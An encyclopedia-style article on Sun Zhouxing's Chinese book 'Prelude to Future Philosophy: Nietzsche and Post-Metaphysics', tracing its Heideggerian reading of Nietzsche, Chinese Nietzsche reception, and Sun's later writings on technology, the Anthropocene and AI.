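# Sun Zhouxing's "Prelude to Future Philosophy: Nietzsche and Post-Metaphysics"

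## Before the book: Sun Zhouxing as reader of Nietzsche and Heidegger

*Prelude to Future Philosophy: Nietzsche and Post-Metaphysics* (《未来哲学序曲——尼采与后形而上学》) is a Chinese-language book by Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴), a leading translator and interpreter of the German philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Martin Heidegger. Sun asks what philosophy can still do once metaphysics has ended and technology shapes human life. Metaphysics here means the Western tradition, from Plato on, that explains the changing world by something permanent behind or above it. Post-metaphysics is thinking that no longer relies on such a ground. Sun calls his proposal future philosophy (未来哲学), which starts from the technological age and the human future. The book became the first part of a trilogy on the subject.

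The *Prelude* was of interest partly because Chinese readers already knew Sun as a translator, and with this book he began a programme of his own. Su Manyi 苏蔓薏 (2026), in *来自哲学与艺术的思考*, an interview for the business news outlet Yicai, credits him as chief editor of a 30-volume edition of Heidegger and a 14-volume edition of Nietzsche, and remarks that nobody reading either philosopher in Chinese can avoid the "Sun translations". *Interpreting Heidegger in China* (Wang and Wang, 2026) treats him as one of the two representative figures of Heidegger studies in mainland China. The other, Zhang Xianglong, read Heidegger alongside Confucian and Daoist thought, whereas Sun started from nihilism and the dominance of technology, which he saw as the crisis of modernity.

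### From Heidegger to Nietzsche

Sun came to Nietzsche through Heidegger. His Chinese translation of Heidegger's two-volume *Nietzsche*, based largely on lecture courses that began in 1936, came out in Beijing in 2002. In a 2010 afterword, which Huang cites in *Die gegenwärtige Nietzsche-Forschung in China*, Sun wrote that this publication had led him to translate Nietzsche's complete works. The new translation follows Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari's critical German edition, which Chinese translators began using only after 2000, and includes that edition's philological notes as footnotes. Three volumes were out by 2015: *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* and two volumes of late notebooks.

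Heidegger put great weight on those same notebooks. He joined the committee for a critical Nietzsche edition in 1935. Three years later, as Michailowski recounts in *In der Welt der selbstfahrenden Autos*, he wrote to his brother that the attempt to bring Nietzsche's real work to light from the unpublished papers might fail.

According to Wang and Wang, Sun holds that Heidegger's early thinking about human existence and his later thinking about being, language and poetry run in parallel, where many scholars divide them into two periods. In Sun's reading, both serve a single task, a philosophy that is not theoretical and does not proceed by inference and argument. He sees a kinship between this philosophy and traditional Chinese thought, which in his view also resists the Western preference for logic and formalization. Sun translates Heidegger's *Ereignis*, usually "event" or "appropriation"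 in English, as *benyou* (本有). The translation gave its name to the Benyou Art Space, which he helped to found in 2018 inside a biomedical incubator in Shanghai.

### What Nietzsche attacked, and what he put forward

In the *Republic*, Plato sets the pattern for metaphysics. He separates the changing things people see and touch from the unchanging Forms, such as justice itself, which only thought can reach, and he treats the changing things as lesser copies. Wu Xiaoming 吴晓明 argues in *再论中西哲学之根本差别* that there is no metaphysics in the general sense without a division between a supersensible and a sensible world, and that traditional Chinese philosophy never made this division. If he is right, a Chinese book about the end of metaphysics is about the end of something that was not originally Chinese, though its consequences, including modern technology, reached China long ago.

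Nietzsche (1844–1900) was a classical philologist before he was a philosopher. As Anderson (2017) relates in *Friedrich Nietzsche*, he became a professor at Basel at 24, resigned in 1879 because of ill health, and then published a book almost every year until his collapse in January 1889. His case against metaphysics was already taking shape in *Human, All Too Human* (1878). Sun Yunping 孫雲平 (2011), in *尼采《人性的，太人性的》之形上學解構及其意涵*, finds five charges there: metaphysicians think in fixed opposites, hold doctrines that arose by historical accident, presuppose identities, invent their objects, and explain nothing about the world.

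Ten years later, in *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche compressed the history of Platonism into a single page under the heading "How the 'True World' Finally Became a Fable". At first the wise and virtuous can live in the true world. Wang Min'an 汪民安, in *尼采如何对待启蒙？*, points out that at this stage the true world still lies on this side, within human reach, even if only a few people get there. Christianity then turns it into a promise, and Kant turns it into something unknowable that still imposes duties. Eventually the true world serves no purpose and people drop it. In the last and difficult step, Nietzsche abolishes the apparent world as well, because "apparent" had a meaning only by contrast with "true". Anyone who wants to think after metaphysics therefore cannot simply return to the world of the senses as Plato described it.

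Nietzsche's doctrines of the death of God and nihilism matter for Sun's book. In *The Gay Science* (1882), a madman runs into a marketplace and cries that God is dead and that "we have killed him". His listeners already don't believe in God, but they haven't noticed that their morality depended on the belief they gave up. The result is nihilism, in which the highest values lose their authority and nothing replaces them. In a notebook entry of 1887, Nietzsche describes it as the lack of any answer to the question "why?".

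Will to power is Nietzsche's term for the drive of living things to grow, overcome and interpret, and Zarathustra explains it in the chapter "On Self-Overcoming". Interpretation is as much a part of it as force. In *從「隱喻」到「權力意志」*, Liu Canglong 劉滄龍 (2013) traces the idea to an unpublished essay of 1873, in which Nietzsche argued that knowledge arises from a bodily drive to form metaphors.

Eternal recurrence is the thought that everything returns endlessly in the same form. *The Gay Science* presents it as a test. A demon tells you that you will live this life again in every detail, and Nietzsche asks whether you would curse or bless the demon. In *Ecce Homo* he called eternal recurrence the basic conception of *Zarathustra*.

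The prologue of *Zarathustra* describes two possible human futures. The overman creates new values, while the last man wants only comfort, avoids risk and believes he has invented happiness. Zarathustra offers the crowd the overman and warns it against the last man, but the crowd asks for the last man.

### Nietzsche as the last metaphysician

Nietzsche described his philosophy as inverted Platonism. Heidegger accepted the description but concluded that inverting Platonism preserves its structure, so Nietzsche completes metaphysics rather than leaving it. He argues in *Nietzsche*, roughly, that metaphysics always includes an account of what beings as a whole are and how they exist. On Heidegger's reading, Nietzsche provides both, since he holds that everything is will to power and exists as eternal recurrence. Even the permanence Plato sought returns, because a world of becoming that recurs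 forever is in its own way constant. Truth and goodness become values that the will sets up to increase itself, and nothing outside the will is left to limit it.

Several Chinese philosophers have worked with this scheme. In *形而上学发展史上的三次翻转*, Yu Wujin 俞吾金 places Nietzsche beside Schopenhauer in a reversal within modern metaphysics, in which will displaces reason but the human subject stays at the centre. Yu also classes Heidegger's late thought as another metaphysics, which Heidegger would not have accepted.

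Heidegger's reading of Nietzsche faces serious objections. Nietzsche nowhere assigns will to power and eternal recurrence the two places that Heidegger gives them, and much of the evidence for this reading comes from notes that Nietzsche did not publish. Liu Xiaofeng 刘小枫, in *尼采的微言大义*, sides with Heidegger's former student Karl Löwith, who thought that Heidegger passed over what Nietzsche wrote and gave his own views instead. Heidegger is therefore an unreliable guide to what Nietzsche meant. His other claim, that a will without outside limits is the spirit of the technological age, does not depend on whether he read Nietzsche correctly, and it is the claim that leads towards Sun's book.

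Heidegger worked that claim out in the lecture "The Question Concerning Technology" (1953), though Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, finds him already concerned with the question by 1951. Heidegger argued that the essence of technology is a way in which things show themselves, and not the stock of tools people usually have in mind or anything else technical. He called it *Ge-stell*, or "enframing", in which everything appears as a resource to be ordered, stored and put to use. His example is a power station on the Rhine. Unlike an old wooden bridge, the plant makes the river appear as a supplier of water pressure. In a later address he spoke of nature as a giant filling station. Human beings are ordered in the same way, and calculation comes to be accepted as the only kind of thinking.

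Michailowski stresses that Heidegger sought a free relation to the technical world and regarded both optimism and pessimism about it as too shallow. Heidegger did not recommend giving up machines. On Michailowski's reading, metaphysics must be completed before it can be overcome, so the way out leads through the technological age. But Heidegger offered no guarantee that anyone would get through it, and he thought philosophy could do little more than prepare people and wait. Readers who look to philosophy for ideas about the human future will find that meagre.

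### Essence and existence

Sun's most important early statement on these matters is a 2004 article in the journal *Chinese Social Sciences*, "Essence and Existence: The Existential Route in Western Metaphysics". The title refers to the old distinction between what a thing is, its essence, and the fact that it is, its existence. We can say what a unicorn is even though there are no unicorns. In the second volume of *Nietzsche*, Heidegger traced the distinction back to Plato, who put the "what" first, in the Form, and Aristotle, who gave priority to the individual thing that is actually there. Heidegger then followed two lines from this beginning through Western metaphysics.

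Heidegger claimed to have moved beyond both the philosophy of essence and the philosophy of existence. Sun did not quite accept this. According to Wang and Wang, he counts Heidegger as a representative of the philosophy of existence, a judgement he drew from Heidegger's early writings and from translating his *Nietzsche*. This reading gives post-metaphysical thinkers predecessors to work with, in a Western tradition that never started from fixed essences. Hao Yichun 郝亿春 (2014), in *马克思哲学之为“虚无主义”的来龙去脉*, shows that Heidegger's verdict on Marx as a nihilist also depends on the distinction between essence and existence, and argues that the distinction is the wrong measure for Marx, who belongs to practical philosophy.

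Wang and Wang, citing Heidegger's second volume, warn that a narrow philosophy of existence can become an extreme subjectivism. The danger is presumably that, if no essence determines what human beings are, each person must determine it by existing and choosing, and the self may then become the permanent ground that metaphysicians used to look for elsewhere. Heidegger made a similar complaint in his "Letter on Humanism" about Jean-Paul Sartre's claim that existence precedes essence. He wrote that reversing a metaphysical sentence produces another metaphysical sentence. He had already made this charge against Nietzsche, and it could also be made against anyone who takes Nietzsche and the existence line as the way out of metaphysics. Wang and Wang do not think the charge is fatal, and they still consider the line's resistance to essences very important for twentieth-century philosophy.

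### Nietzsche in China

Earlier Chinese readers had mostly read Nietzsche for other reasons. The reformer Liang Qichao mentioned him in 1902 and criticized him harshly, according to Cheung's *Nietzsche in China (1904-1992)* (1992). Liang called Nietzsche's doctrine "individualism" and contrasted it with Marx's "socialism", as Zhang notes in *Eine aufklärerische Interpretation von Nietzsches nichtaufklärerischer "individuellen Existenz"*. Attitudes changed around the May Fourth movement of 1919. Hu Shi described the new culture as a "transvaluation of all values", and the writer Lu Xun, who hoped to reform the national character, translated the prologue of *Zarathustra*. In the 1930s and 1940s, according to Cheung, the Nationalist government's experiments with fascism encouraged fascist readings of Nietzsche. Left-wing intellectuals attacked these readings, and the philosopher He Lin answered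 that Nietzsche should be read aesthetically, not politically.

After 2000 the most influential reading was Liu Xiaofeng's. In an essay published in the magazine *Shuwu* in 2000, he argued that Nietzsche wrote on two levels. On this view, philosophers seek truth, the people live by settled beliefs about good and evil, and a philosopher who says everything aloud endangers both. Liu considers the doctrines of will to power and eternal recurrence less important than Nietzsche's long hesitation over whether to speak at all, which he compares to the reformer Kang Youwei's decision not to publish most of his utopian *Book of Great Unity*. Chen Jiaqi 陈家琪 (2001), in *在学问之外*, observed that this reading makes lying a justified way of life for philosophers. Liu Senlin 刘森林 (2020), in *何为尼采“虚无主义”的隐微义*, rejected the idea that Nietzsche's hidden teaching is that everything is empty. He argued that Nietzsche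 judged nihilism from the standpoint of real individuals, and that only someone imagining himself a god would call all human striving void.

Liu Xiaofeng also edits a Nietzsche series, a rival to Sun's. When Huang surveyed the field in 2015, four readings were dominant: Nietzsche as a guide to living, as a metaphysician, as a postmodern thinker of the body, and as a secret opponent of the Enlightenment. Huang gave Sun as the example of the metaphysical reading, which follows Heidegger. Huang did not mention technology in describing any of the four.

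## The book's argument: Nietzsche, the end of metaphysics and technology

Shanghai People's Publishing House probably published the first edition of the *Prelude* in 2016, about a year after Huang's survey. Sun had already spoken on Nietzsche and the Enlightenment in China at a Berlin conference in October 2013 (schedule in FU Berlin, 2013).

### The title

Nietzsche subtitled *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) "Prelude to a Philosophy of the Future", and Sun's title is a close Chinese equivalent. The German *Vorspiel* and Sun's *xuqu* (序曲) can both mean a musical prelude, and both imply that the main work is still to come. Ludwig Feuerbach had already used a similar phrase in the title of his *Principles of the Philosophy of the Future* (1843).

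In the preface to *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche called Plato's invention of pure spirit and the good in itself the most dangerous error so far. Later in the book he distinguished philosophical labourers such as Kant and Hegel, who put existing values in order, from genuine philosophers, who create values and decide where humanity should go. He thought a genuine philosopher belongs to tomorrow and is always at odds with his own day.

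Schacht, in *Nietzsche Pursued* (2024), treats this philosophy of the future as a project Nietzsche had only just begun when he collapsed. Its aim was to turn Western thought away from nihilism and towards the affirmation of life. Schacht continues it through topics such as naturalism, perspectivism, morality and music, while Sun continues it through technology, on which Nietzsche left only scattered remarks. In *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880), Nietzsche described the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph as premises whose thousand-year conclusion nobody had yet dared to draw. Seven years later, in *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he called it hubris that modern people violate nature with machines and the thoughtless inventiveness of engineers. Stegmaier points out in *Nietzsche's Orientation toward the Future* that Nietzsche often wrote about the future, but that Nietzsche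 research has rarely taken up the subject.

### The argument in five steps

This section reconstructs the book's argument from Sun's other writings and from Wang and Wang's account of his work. The book's chapters may present the steps in a different order.

1. Metaphysicians promised something permanent behind the changing world. They expected it to explain why things are as they are, and also to tell people how to live. In the *Republic* both depend on the Form of the Good: it makes the other Forms knowable, and rulers must have seen it in order to govern well. Christians later looked to God for both. Since knowledge and morality rested on the same support, anyone who damaged it would damage both.

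2. Nietzsche undermined the promise, mostly without trying to prove it false. In *Human, All Too Human* he conceded that a metaphysical world might exist, but thought that knowledge of it would be even less use than a chemical analysis of water is to a sailor in a storm. He then explained the belief by its history and by the needs it served. Anderson notes that scholars often group him with Marx and Freud for this habit of looking behind people's stated ideas. On Sun Yunping's reading, the critique of metaphysics gave Nietzsche the philosophical grounds for his nihilism and for his revaluation of all values.

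3. Once the permanent ground has gone, people face nihilism and technological domination together. Technological domination (技术统治) is Sun's term for a condition in which technology, more than politics or tradition, sets the terms of human life. According to Wang and Wang, he regards the two as interrelated elements of one crisis, the crisis of modernity. Heidegger's work suggests how they connect. If no purpose has authority over the will, people can still ask how to get more of whatever they happen to want, and calculation is very good at answering that. The influence may also run the other way. According to the summary of Sun's later book *The Reasons for an Active Life* (2023) in the library catalogue of Chongqing Technology and Business University, artificial intelligence, genetic technology and surveillance keep shaking people's values, and emptiness has become the symptom of the age.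 The remedy Sun offers there is Nietzsche's "active nihilism" (积极的虚无主义), and he holds that life is worth living actively whether the world is good or not.

4. Philosophers must therefore take their measure from the future. They can no longer appeal to an eternal order, and traditions that formed before modern technology may not fit the lives people now lead. Wang and Wang report Sun's view that civilization has passed into a technological age and needs a new philosophy for that reason. Heidegger had also looked ahead. Chen Jiaying 陳嘉映 (2012), in *未來之思的臆測*, explains that Heidegger saw his own thought as a transition, after the age of metaphysics had ended and before the next had begun. His "future thinking" was to prepare another beginning and would no longer treat its subject as an object to describe. Sun's subject is more concrete, since he wants to know what will become of human beings.

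5. Sun asks for thinking that is individual, worldly and creative. Wang and Wang take these requirements from his *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (2020), where he makes the philosophy of existence a precondition for future philosophy because it already has these features. Roughly, individual thinking starts from a particular person's life, which no general essence determines. It is worldly if it starts among things and other people, and creative if it produces values and possibilities that nobody could have found ready-made. Sun also recommends what he calls "non-identical thinking", which keeps the two sides of a duality apart without reducing one to the other. He had worked on duality since his doctoral dissertation.

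The fourth step has a gap. Even if the past supplies no standard, the future may not supply one either, because people must already value something to prefer one future to another. Nietzsche's eternal recurrence gives a partial answer. It tests a life without appealing to an eternal order behind the world, but a contented last man might also pass the test.

### The "true world" as an example

Nietzsche's one-page history in *Twilight of the Idols* shows how much further the second step goes than ordinary unbelief. He numbered six stages:

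1. The wise, the pious and the virtuous can reach the true world. They live in it, as Plato thought he did.
2. Nobody can reach it for now, but Christianity promises it to the sinner who repents.
3. Nobody can reach it, prove it or promise it, but the thought of it still consoles people and imposes duties on them. This is Kant's version.
4. People notice that they have never reached the true world and so know nothing about it. Something unknown cannot impose duties. Nietzsche calls this the cockcrow of positivism, the view that only observable facts count as knowledge.
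5. The idea has no use left, and free spirits get rid of it over a cheerful breakfast.
6. Nietzsche asks which world remains, and whether it is perhaps the apparent one. He answers that it went when the true world did. It is noon, when shadows are shortest, and Zarathustra begins.

Wang Min'an treats the Enlightenment, represented by Kant, as the newest form of Platonism. A person who gives up the church for universal reason has therefore reached only the third stage.

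At the fifth stage, people have dropped the true world but may still think of what remains as "mere" appearance, or as the bare facts. At the sixth, they give up that description too, because it depends on a contrast with the true world. Similarly, if no bank had ever issued genuine banknotes, the notes in people's wallets would not be counterfeit, and people would have to describe them in some other way.

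Only one world is left, so nobody can rank it below another. Nietzsche did not think the senses simply report this world. In the chapter before the fable, he wrote that the senses do not lie when they show change and passing away, and that people introduce the lie when they turn what the senses show into lasting things and substances. In the *Genealogy* he added that all seeing is from a perspective. Someone at the sixth stage therefore has many perspectives and no position outside them from which to decide which is right.

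This matters for Sun's third step, because a technological society can function quite well at the fifth stage. Its members have no use for a true world, consider only what they can measure, and don't have to ask what the measuring is for, a question they would have to ask at the sixth stage.

### Does the end of metaphysics explain technology?

Heidegger thought that modern technology grew out of metaphysics. In his account, Plato tied being to what the mind can see, Descartes tied it to what a subject can represent and calculate, and Nietzsche tied it to what the will can use. He thought people had to see the world this way before they could build modern machines.

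Nietzsche did not give this account of himself. In *Heidegger On Being And Acting*, Reiner Schürmann warns that explaining the six "basic words" Heidegger took from Nietzsche, which include "nihilism" and "overman", does not explain Nietzsche's thought. When Heidegger adopted the words, he replaced Nietzsche's moment in history with the technological one. Anyone who derives technological domination from the end of metaphysics is therefore relying on Heidegger, even when the vocabulary is Nietzsche's.

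There are historical reasons to doubt the derivation. Factories and steam power spread through Britain while most people there still believed in God. Heidegger could reply that the calculating outlook had already appeared in seventeenth-century science. China is a harder case because, if Wu Xiaoming is right that traditional Chinese philosophy never divided the world in two, it became a technological society without having had a metaphysics of its own to lose. War, trade and state policy brought Western machines to China, and they seem to explain the change at least as well as the idea that China imported Western metaphysics along with the machines.

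Sun has also explained technology differently. In *马克思的技术批判与未来社会* (2019), he finds an essential connection between Marx's critique of technology and his critique of capitalist society, which centres on alienated labour. On an account like Marx's, factory owners install machines because competitors would otherwise ruin them, whatever their metaphysical beliefs.

One can more easily defend the weaker claim that the loss of shared values removed some limits on technology and that technology then made new values harder to establish. This claim is enough for Sun's third step, since two things can form one crisis without one having caused the other. But if metaphysics did not produce technological domination, philosophers will not weaken that domination just by getting beyond metaphysics.

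### Last metaphysician or first post-metaphysical thinker

Sun's subtitle, *Nietzsche and Post-Metaphysics*, is hard to reconcile with Heidegger's verdict that Nietzsche was the last metaphysician. According to *尼采：最后一位形而上学家*, a paper from a journal of Beijing University of Technology, Nietzsche traced nihilism to metaphysics and wanted to overcome both, but Heidegger argued that Nietzsche had completed both by building an extreme metaphysics of subjectivity. The paper concludes that Heidegger's verdict is open to dispute. *What Is Philosophy for Nietzsche?* (2014), a master's thesis from Duke University, comes close to Heidegger on one point, since it treats the will to power as a substitute for metaphysics, one with nihilistic tendencies that Nietzsche then had to overcome.

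Stegmaier objects that Heidegger pushed Nietzsche back into the old metaphysics. In his other work on *Zarathustra*, Stegmaier stresses the scenes in which Nietzsche presents his doctrines. Others tend to misunderstand Zarathustra's teachings in these scenes. The crowd laughs at the overman, and Zarathustra's animals turn eternal recurrence into a barrel-organ tune. On this view, readers who take the doctrines out of these scenes and combine them into an account of everything that exists end up with Heidegger's system.

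Nietzsche's own texts support both readings. In an 1885 notebook he asserted that the world is will to power and nothing besides. In section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil* he reached almost the same claim, but only through a series of suppositions, any of which a reader may reject. Heidegger preferred the notebooks, but readers who give more weight to what Nietzsche chose to publish will find Stegmaier's objection persuasive.

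Heidegger's label "last metaphysician" leaves out a concession he made in his first lecture course on Nietzsche, part of the two-volume work that Sun translated. Discussing the sixth stage of the fable, he granted that in Nietzsche's last creative year the inversion of Platonism was becoming a way of twisting free from it. He added that Nietzsche went mad at that very time.

Nietzsche can be both a metaphysical and a post-metaphysical thinker if the two descriptions apply to different parts of his work. The will to power still has the form of a metaphysical answer, since it is a general theory of what everything is. At the sixth stage of the fable, Nietzsche gives up the contrast between the true and apparent worlds on which such answers depended. Sun's interest in the existence line of Western philosophy fits this post-metaphysical Nietzsche better. But his diagnosis of technology draws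 on the metaphysical Nietzsche, whom Heidegger reads as the philosopher of the unlimited will. If Stegmaier is right that this figure is largely Heidegger's invention, Sun must defend the diagnosis without appealing to Nietzsche's authority.

### Is the overman a technically altered being?

If philosophers are to take their standards from the future, they need some idea of who will live in it. According to *超人的影子？* (2020), an essay in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, Zarathustra sees only two roads after the death of God, leading to the overman or the last man. Early Chinese readers focused on the overman and hoped for a change of character. The philosopher Li Shicen wrote in 1931 that he was introducing the idea because the Chinese nation was too listless and fond of comfort. The essay suggests that the last man, whom scholars have mostly treated as the overman's shadow, may be the more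 important figure.

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits, have interpreted the overman in biological terms. Fuller's *Nietzschean Meditations* returns to the Nietzsche popular before the Second World War, with the overman as the herald of a new sort of being, and builds on it a transhumanism less cautious and pessimistic than current posthumanist thought. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner edits the series in which Fuller's book appears and wrote the chapter on Nietzsche and technology in Schussler's edited collection. In a 2009 article, he argued that the overman and the transhumanists' posthuman are fundamentally alike. On his reading, even Nietzsche's "higher humans" remain within the limits of the species, while the overman exceeds those limits. Nietzsche expected education to prepare the way for the overman. Sorgner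 thinks that educating a child and altering its genes are structurally similar things for parents to do, so a Nietzschean has no good reason to accept the first and rule out the second.

Some of Zarathustra's words support him. Zarathustra tells the crowd that human beings will be a laughing stock to the overman, as apes are to human beings. But Nietzsche later spoke against the biological reading. In *The Antichrist* he wrote that his problem was not what should succeed humanity in the sequence of species, but what type of human being people should will as more valuable. In *Ecce Homo* he mocked the "scholarly oxen" who had suspected him of Darwinism because of the word "overman".

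In a 2010 reply to Sorgner, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller argued that transhumanists want to improve human life by standards they already accept, such as health, intelligence and long life, whereas Nietzsche wanted to revalue the standards. Nietzsche also thought that people become stronger through suffering and risk, so a technology that removed both would be more likely to produce last men. Sorgner's comparison between education and genetic alteration may survive these objections, because it concerns what a Nietzschean could permit today. But his reading is a weak account of what Nietzsche meant by the overman.

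In his lectures on European nihilism (1940), Heidegger wrote that only the overman suits an unconditional "machine economy". He meant a type of human being who lets the essence of technology rule him completely, so that he can direct its particular processes. Such a person could have an ordinary body and would not need to belong to a new species.

In the abstract of his 2019 paper on Marx, Sun wrote that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are speeding up the technicization of both body and mind, which he called "denaturalization" (非自然化), and that a new human form will follow before long. He compared the resulting civilization to Marx's ideal of a future society, but did not call the new human an overman. There is a good Nietzschean reason to keep the two apart, because Zarathustra calls the overman the meaning of the earth and begs his listeners to remain faithful to the earth, and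 a being whose nature engineers have replaced is not obviously faithful to it. An altered human could still be a last man, healthier and longer-lived but intent on avoiding risk. However, Sun published the abstract about three years after the probable first edition of the *Prelude*, so it is poor evidence for what he thought about the overman when he wrote the book.

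## From one book to a programme: future philosophy up to 2026

In his 2019 article on Marx, Sun extends his discussion of technology beyond Nietzsche and Heidegger. He credits Marx with helping to pioneer the modern philosophy of technology, and he reinterprets communism by asking where technological civilization is heading. He expects the people living in it to no longer be natural humans (自然人类), his term for people whose bodies and minds technology has not yet altered.

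The diagnosis continues that of the *Prelude*, but the hope of something close to Marx's ideal society is new. Neither Nietzsche nor Heidegger expected machines to lead to a good society. Marx did, provided that their ownership changed. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, he argued that machinery reduces the labour a society needs and could give everyone free time, but that the owners of the machines turn the saved time into profit for as long as they own them. In his abstract, Sun relies on technology for much of what Marx expected from a change of ownership, but altering people's bodies and minds doesn't determine who owns the laboratories that do it.

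### *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene*

The Commercial Press published the second book of the trilogy in November 2020. It consists of twelve lectures on "Technology and the Future", based on talks Sun had given. In *技术与未来是一道哲学难题*, a review in *Xinmin Weekly*, Jiang Haofeng 姜浩峰 (2020) reports that Sun joked that he had caught an illness that made him talk nonsense everywhere, and that he revised the texts only because he was bored during the pandemic.

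The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity marks the Earth's strata. Geologists divide periods into epochs. The present period, the Quaternary, contains the Pleistocene and the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago when the last glaciation ended. Sun warns readers not to confuse the Anthropocene with a human "period", a name that some people would give to the whole Quaternary because humans appeared in it. He traces the idea of a human epoch to the geologist Aleksei Pavlov, who proposed it in 1922. As Jiang reports, Sun offers six kinds of evidence that the epoch has begun:

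- radioactive elements in the strata, from nuclear explosions, power stations and leaking waste
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels
- huge quantities of concrete, plastic and aluminium
- the reshaping of the Earth's surface since industrialization
- higher nitrogen levels from fertilizer
- the greenhouse effect

The second and sixth items overlap, since carbon dioxide causes much of the warming. Radioactive fallout is the most useful to geologists because it reached the whole planet within a few years, giving a sharp boundary. A working group later proposed to start the epoch in 1952, using plutonium from bomb tests found in the mud of a Canadian lake. In March 2024 the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld a vote against the proposal. Many opponents agreed that people had transformed the planet but thought the transformation had started thousands of years earlier. The rejection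 does little to weaken Sun's book, because he held that technology and the future are an urgent question whichever epoch we live in.

Sun also used the sociologist Georg Simmel's theory of money to explain what technology does to values. Gold was a virtual substitute for goods, then paper money for gold, and now online payment for paper money. In the process, money put a number on everything of value. Sun then asked whether human beings themselves would become virtual. He discussed Henry Kissinger's essay on artificial intelligence and the end of the Enlightenment. Kissinger worried that AI might change how people think while pursuing the goals they had set, and might reach those goals without being able to explain how.

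In 2020 Sun still thought that AI was at the "weak" stage and far from matching human intelligence in general. But he already held that if people became immortal through AI, humanity would in effect have died out. He may have meant that natural humans are mortal, so a being that cannot die is not one. Nietzsche's Zarathustra says that the last man lives longest, which suggests a different worry, that people might gain endless time and have nothing they want to do with it.

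### Circular time and concrete space

The most original part of the 2020 book concerns time and space. Wang and Wang report Sun's view that future philosophy originates in a change in how people experience both. He argues that the linear experience of time has dissolved since the mid-nineteenth century, along with the awareness of scientific progress that went with it, and that "circular time" (圆性时间) and "concrete space" (实性空间) have taken its place.

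Wang and Wang give no example, but a pianist who has played the same sonata for thirty years can serve as one. In linear time her performances are dated points on a line. Each is over before the next begins, and the later ones ought to be better, as later aircraft are better than earlier ones. The hall she plays in has a certain length, and any other hall with the same measurements would do as well.

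While she is playing, time and space are different for her. When the opening theme returns, she hears it in light of everything that has happened since. How the piece will end already affects how she plays the beginning. The keyboard is close because her hands are used to it, and a friend in the back row may be closer to her than the page-turner at her elbow. Heidegger similarly wrote in *Being and Time* (1927) that the spectacles on a person's nose are further away, in lived terms, than the picture on the opposite wall.

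Sun drew on Heidegger for both concepts. In his early work, Heidegger described the future as the possibilities that already shape how a person lives and determine what her past means to her, rather than as a stretch of time that hasn't arrived yet. Later he wrote of "time-space" (*Zeit-Raum*), in which time and space belong together before anyone measures either.

Under eternal recurrence, the pianist also has to ask whether she could want this evening again, wrong notes included. She cannot excuse the evening as a step towards a better one, because it will return exactly as it was. Circular time differs most in this respect from progress, under which people can always treat the present as a means to something later.

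Nietzsche was wary of the image of the circle. In the *Zarathustra* chapter "On the Vision and the Riddle", two endless paths meet at a gateway named "Moment". A dwarf murmurs that time itself is a circle, and Zarathustra angrily tells him not to make things too easy for himself. In the lectures that Sun translated, Heidegger explained that the dwarf looks at the paths from outside, whereas recurrence concerns someone who stands in the gateway and has to decide. Sun's circular time is faithful to Nietzsche if it describes how a person lives through a moment, but if it is a theory about the shape of time, it repeats the dwarf's view.

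Sun's history is open to doubt. Public faith in progress was at its height in the decades after 1850, with world exhibitions, railways and popular books on evolution. Søren Kierkegaard and Nietzsche broke with that faith, but most of their contemporaries did not. Engineers still plan in linear time, and so does Sun when he predicts that a new human form will arrive before long. People can forecast by the calendar while living by another kind of time, but then the two coexist and linear time has not dissolved.

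### The third book and the institutions

*The Reasons for an Active Life* completes the trilogy. After a book on the end of metaphysics and another on a geological epoch, Sun turned to how an individual can live from day to day. The book has 218 pages and contains seven essays about life in the technological world. Zhejiang Education Press in Hangzhou published it in December 2023, according to the Chongqing library catalogue.

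Sun's remedy, active nihilism, comes from an 1887 notebook entry in which Nietzsche distinguished two kinds of nihilism. Nietzsche saw passive nihilism as a sign of exhaustion and active nihilism as a sign that someone's strength had outgrown the old values. He thought the active kind showed itself mainly in destruction. Sun's version is gentler, a readiness to live actively. It is closer to the affirmation Nietzsche hoped would follow nihilism, and it doesn't tell people which activities are worth choosing.

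The programme also gained an institutional base. The third book appeared in the "Sun Zhouxing Future Philosophy Series". Sun was a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai when the second book came out and had moved to Zhejiang University in Hangzhou by the third. By July 2026 he was dean of its Institute for Future Philosophy (未来哲学研究院) and director of the university library. The Benyou Art Space gave him an audience outside universities. At an exhibition opening there in November 2026, Su heard Sun ask whether there is anything digital technology cannot express and tell the artists that, if there isn't, their trade is over.

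### Technology as fate

机器人全球资讯 (2026) reprinted an interview with Sun, *浙大教授孙周兴：人类被AI取代的未来，还远吗？*, in July of that year. The interview shows how his view of AI had darkened since 2020, but he probably gave it in 2024. The interviewer treats Sora, a video generator that OpenAI first showed in February 2024, as a recent sensation, and mentions a McKinsey report from "last year" whose figures match one of June 2023.

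Here he said that AI puts natural humans at risk of annihilation and that technology has become humanity's fate because no force can resist it any longer. He thought it useless to worry about this and naive to celebrate it. One of his examples was a course he had taught to about a thousand people in total over seven or eight years. After a recording went online, some 200,000 people enrolled in four years. He stopped teaching the course and wondered how many teachers the world still needs.

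When the interviewer asked whether people would end up in a giant *Truman Show*, Sun replied that they had always lived in one. In the film, Truman discovers that his town is a television set and leaves through a door in the painted sky. According to Sun, natural humans invented absolute truth, mainly through philosophy and religion, and they will probably not escape the digital world. This applies the argument of the *Prelude* to computers, since Nietzsche had abolished the true world in his fable and so left people no true world to escape to.

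In the interview, Sun added the idea that people now exist both as bodies and as digital beings, and that the rules of one existence do not hold in the other. To cope with this, he recommended openness to contradiction and a relaxed attitude that he called, in English, "let be". The phrase recalls Heidegger's *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, the ability to use technical devices without becoming dependent on them. Sun also thought every citizen had a duty to join the public discussion of technology. This is hard to reconcile with calling technology fate, because discussion makes sense only if people can still change something.

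### What AI leaves over

Sun took up AI again in "Humans and AI Technology", a lecture at a philosophy conference at Fudan University in Shanghai in the summer of 2026. He asked what AI's "last remainder" is, meaning the area AI cannot enter. *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余？* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that he answered by distinguishing Shannon information from "Gödelian" information, a distinction he took from the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, a pioneer of brain–machine interfaces.

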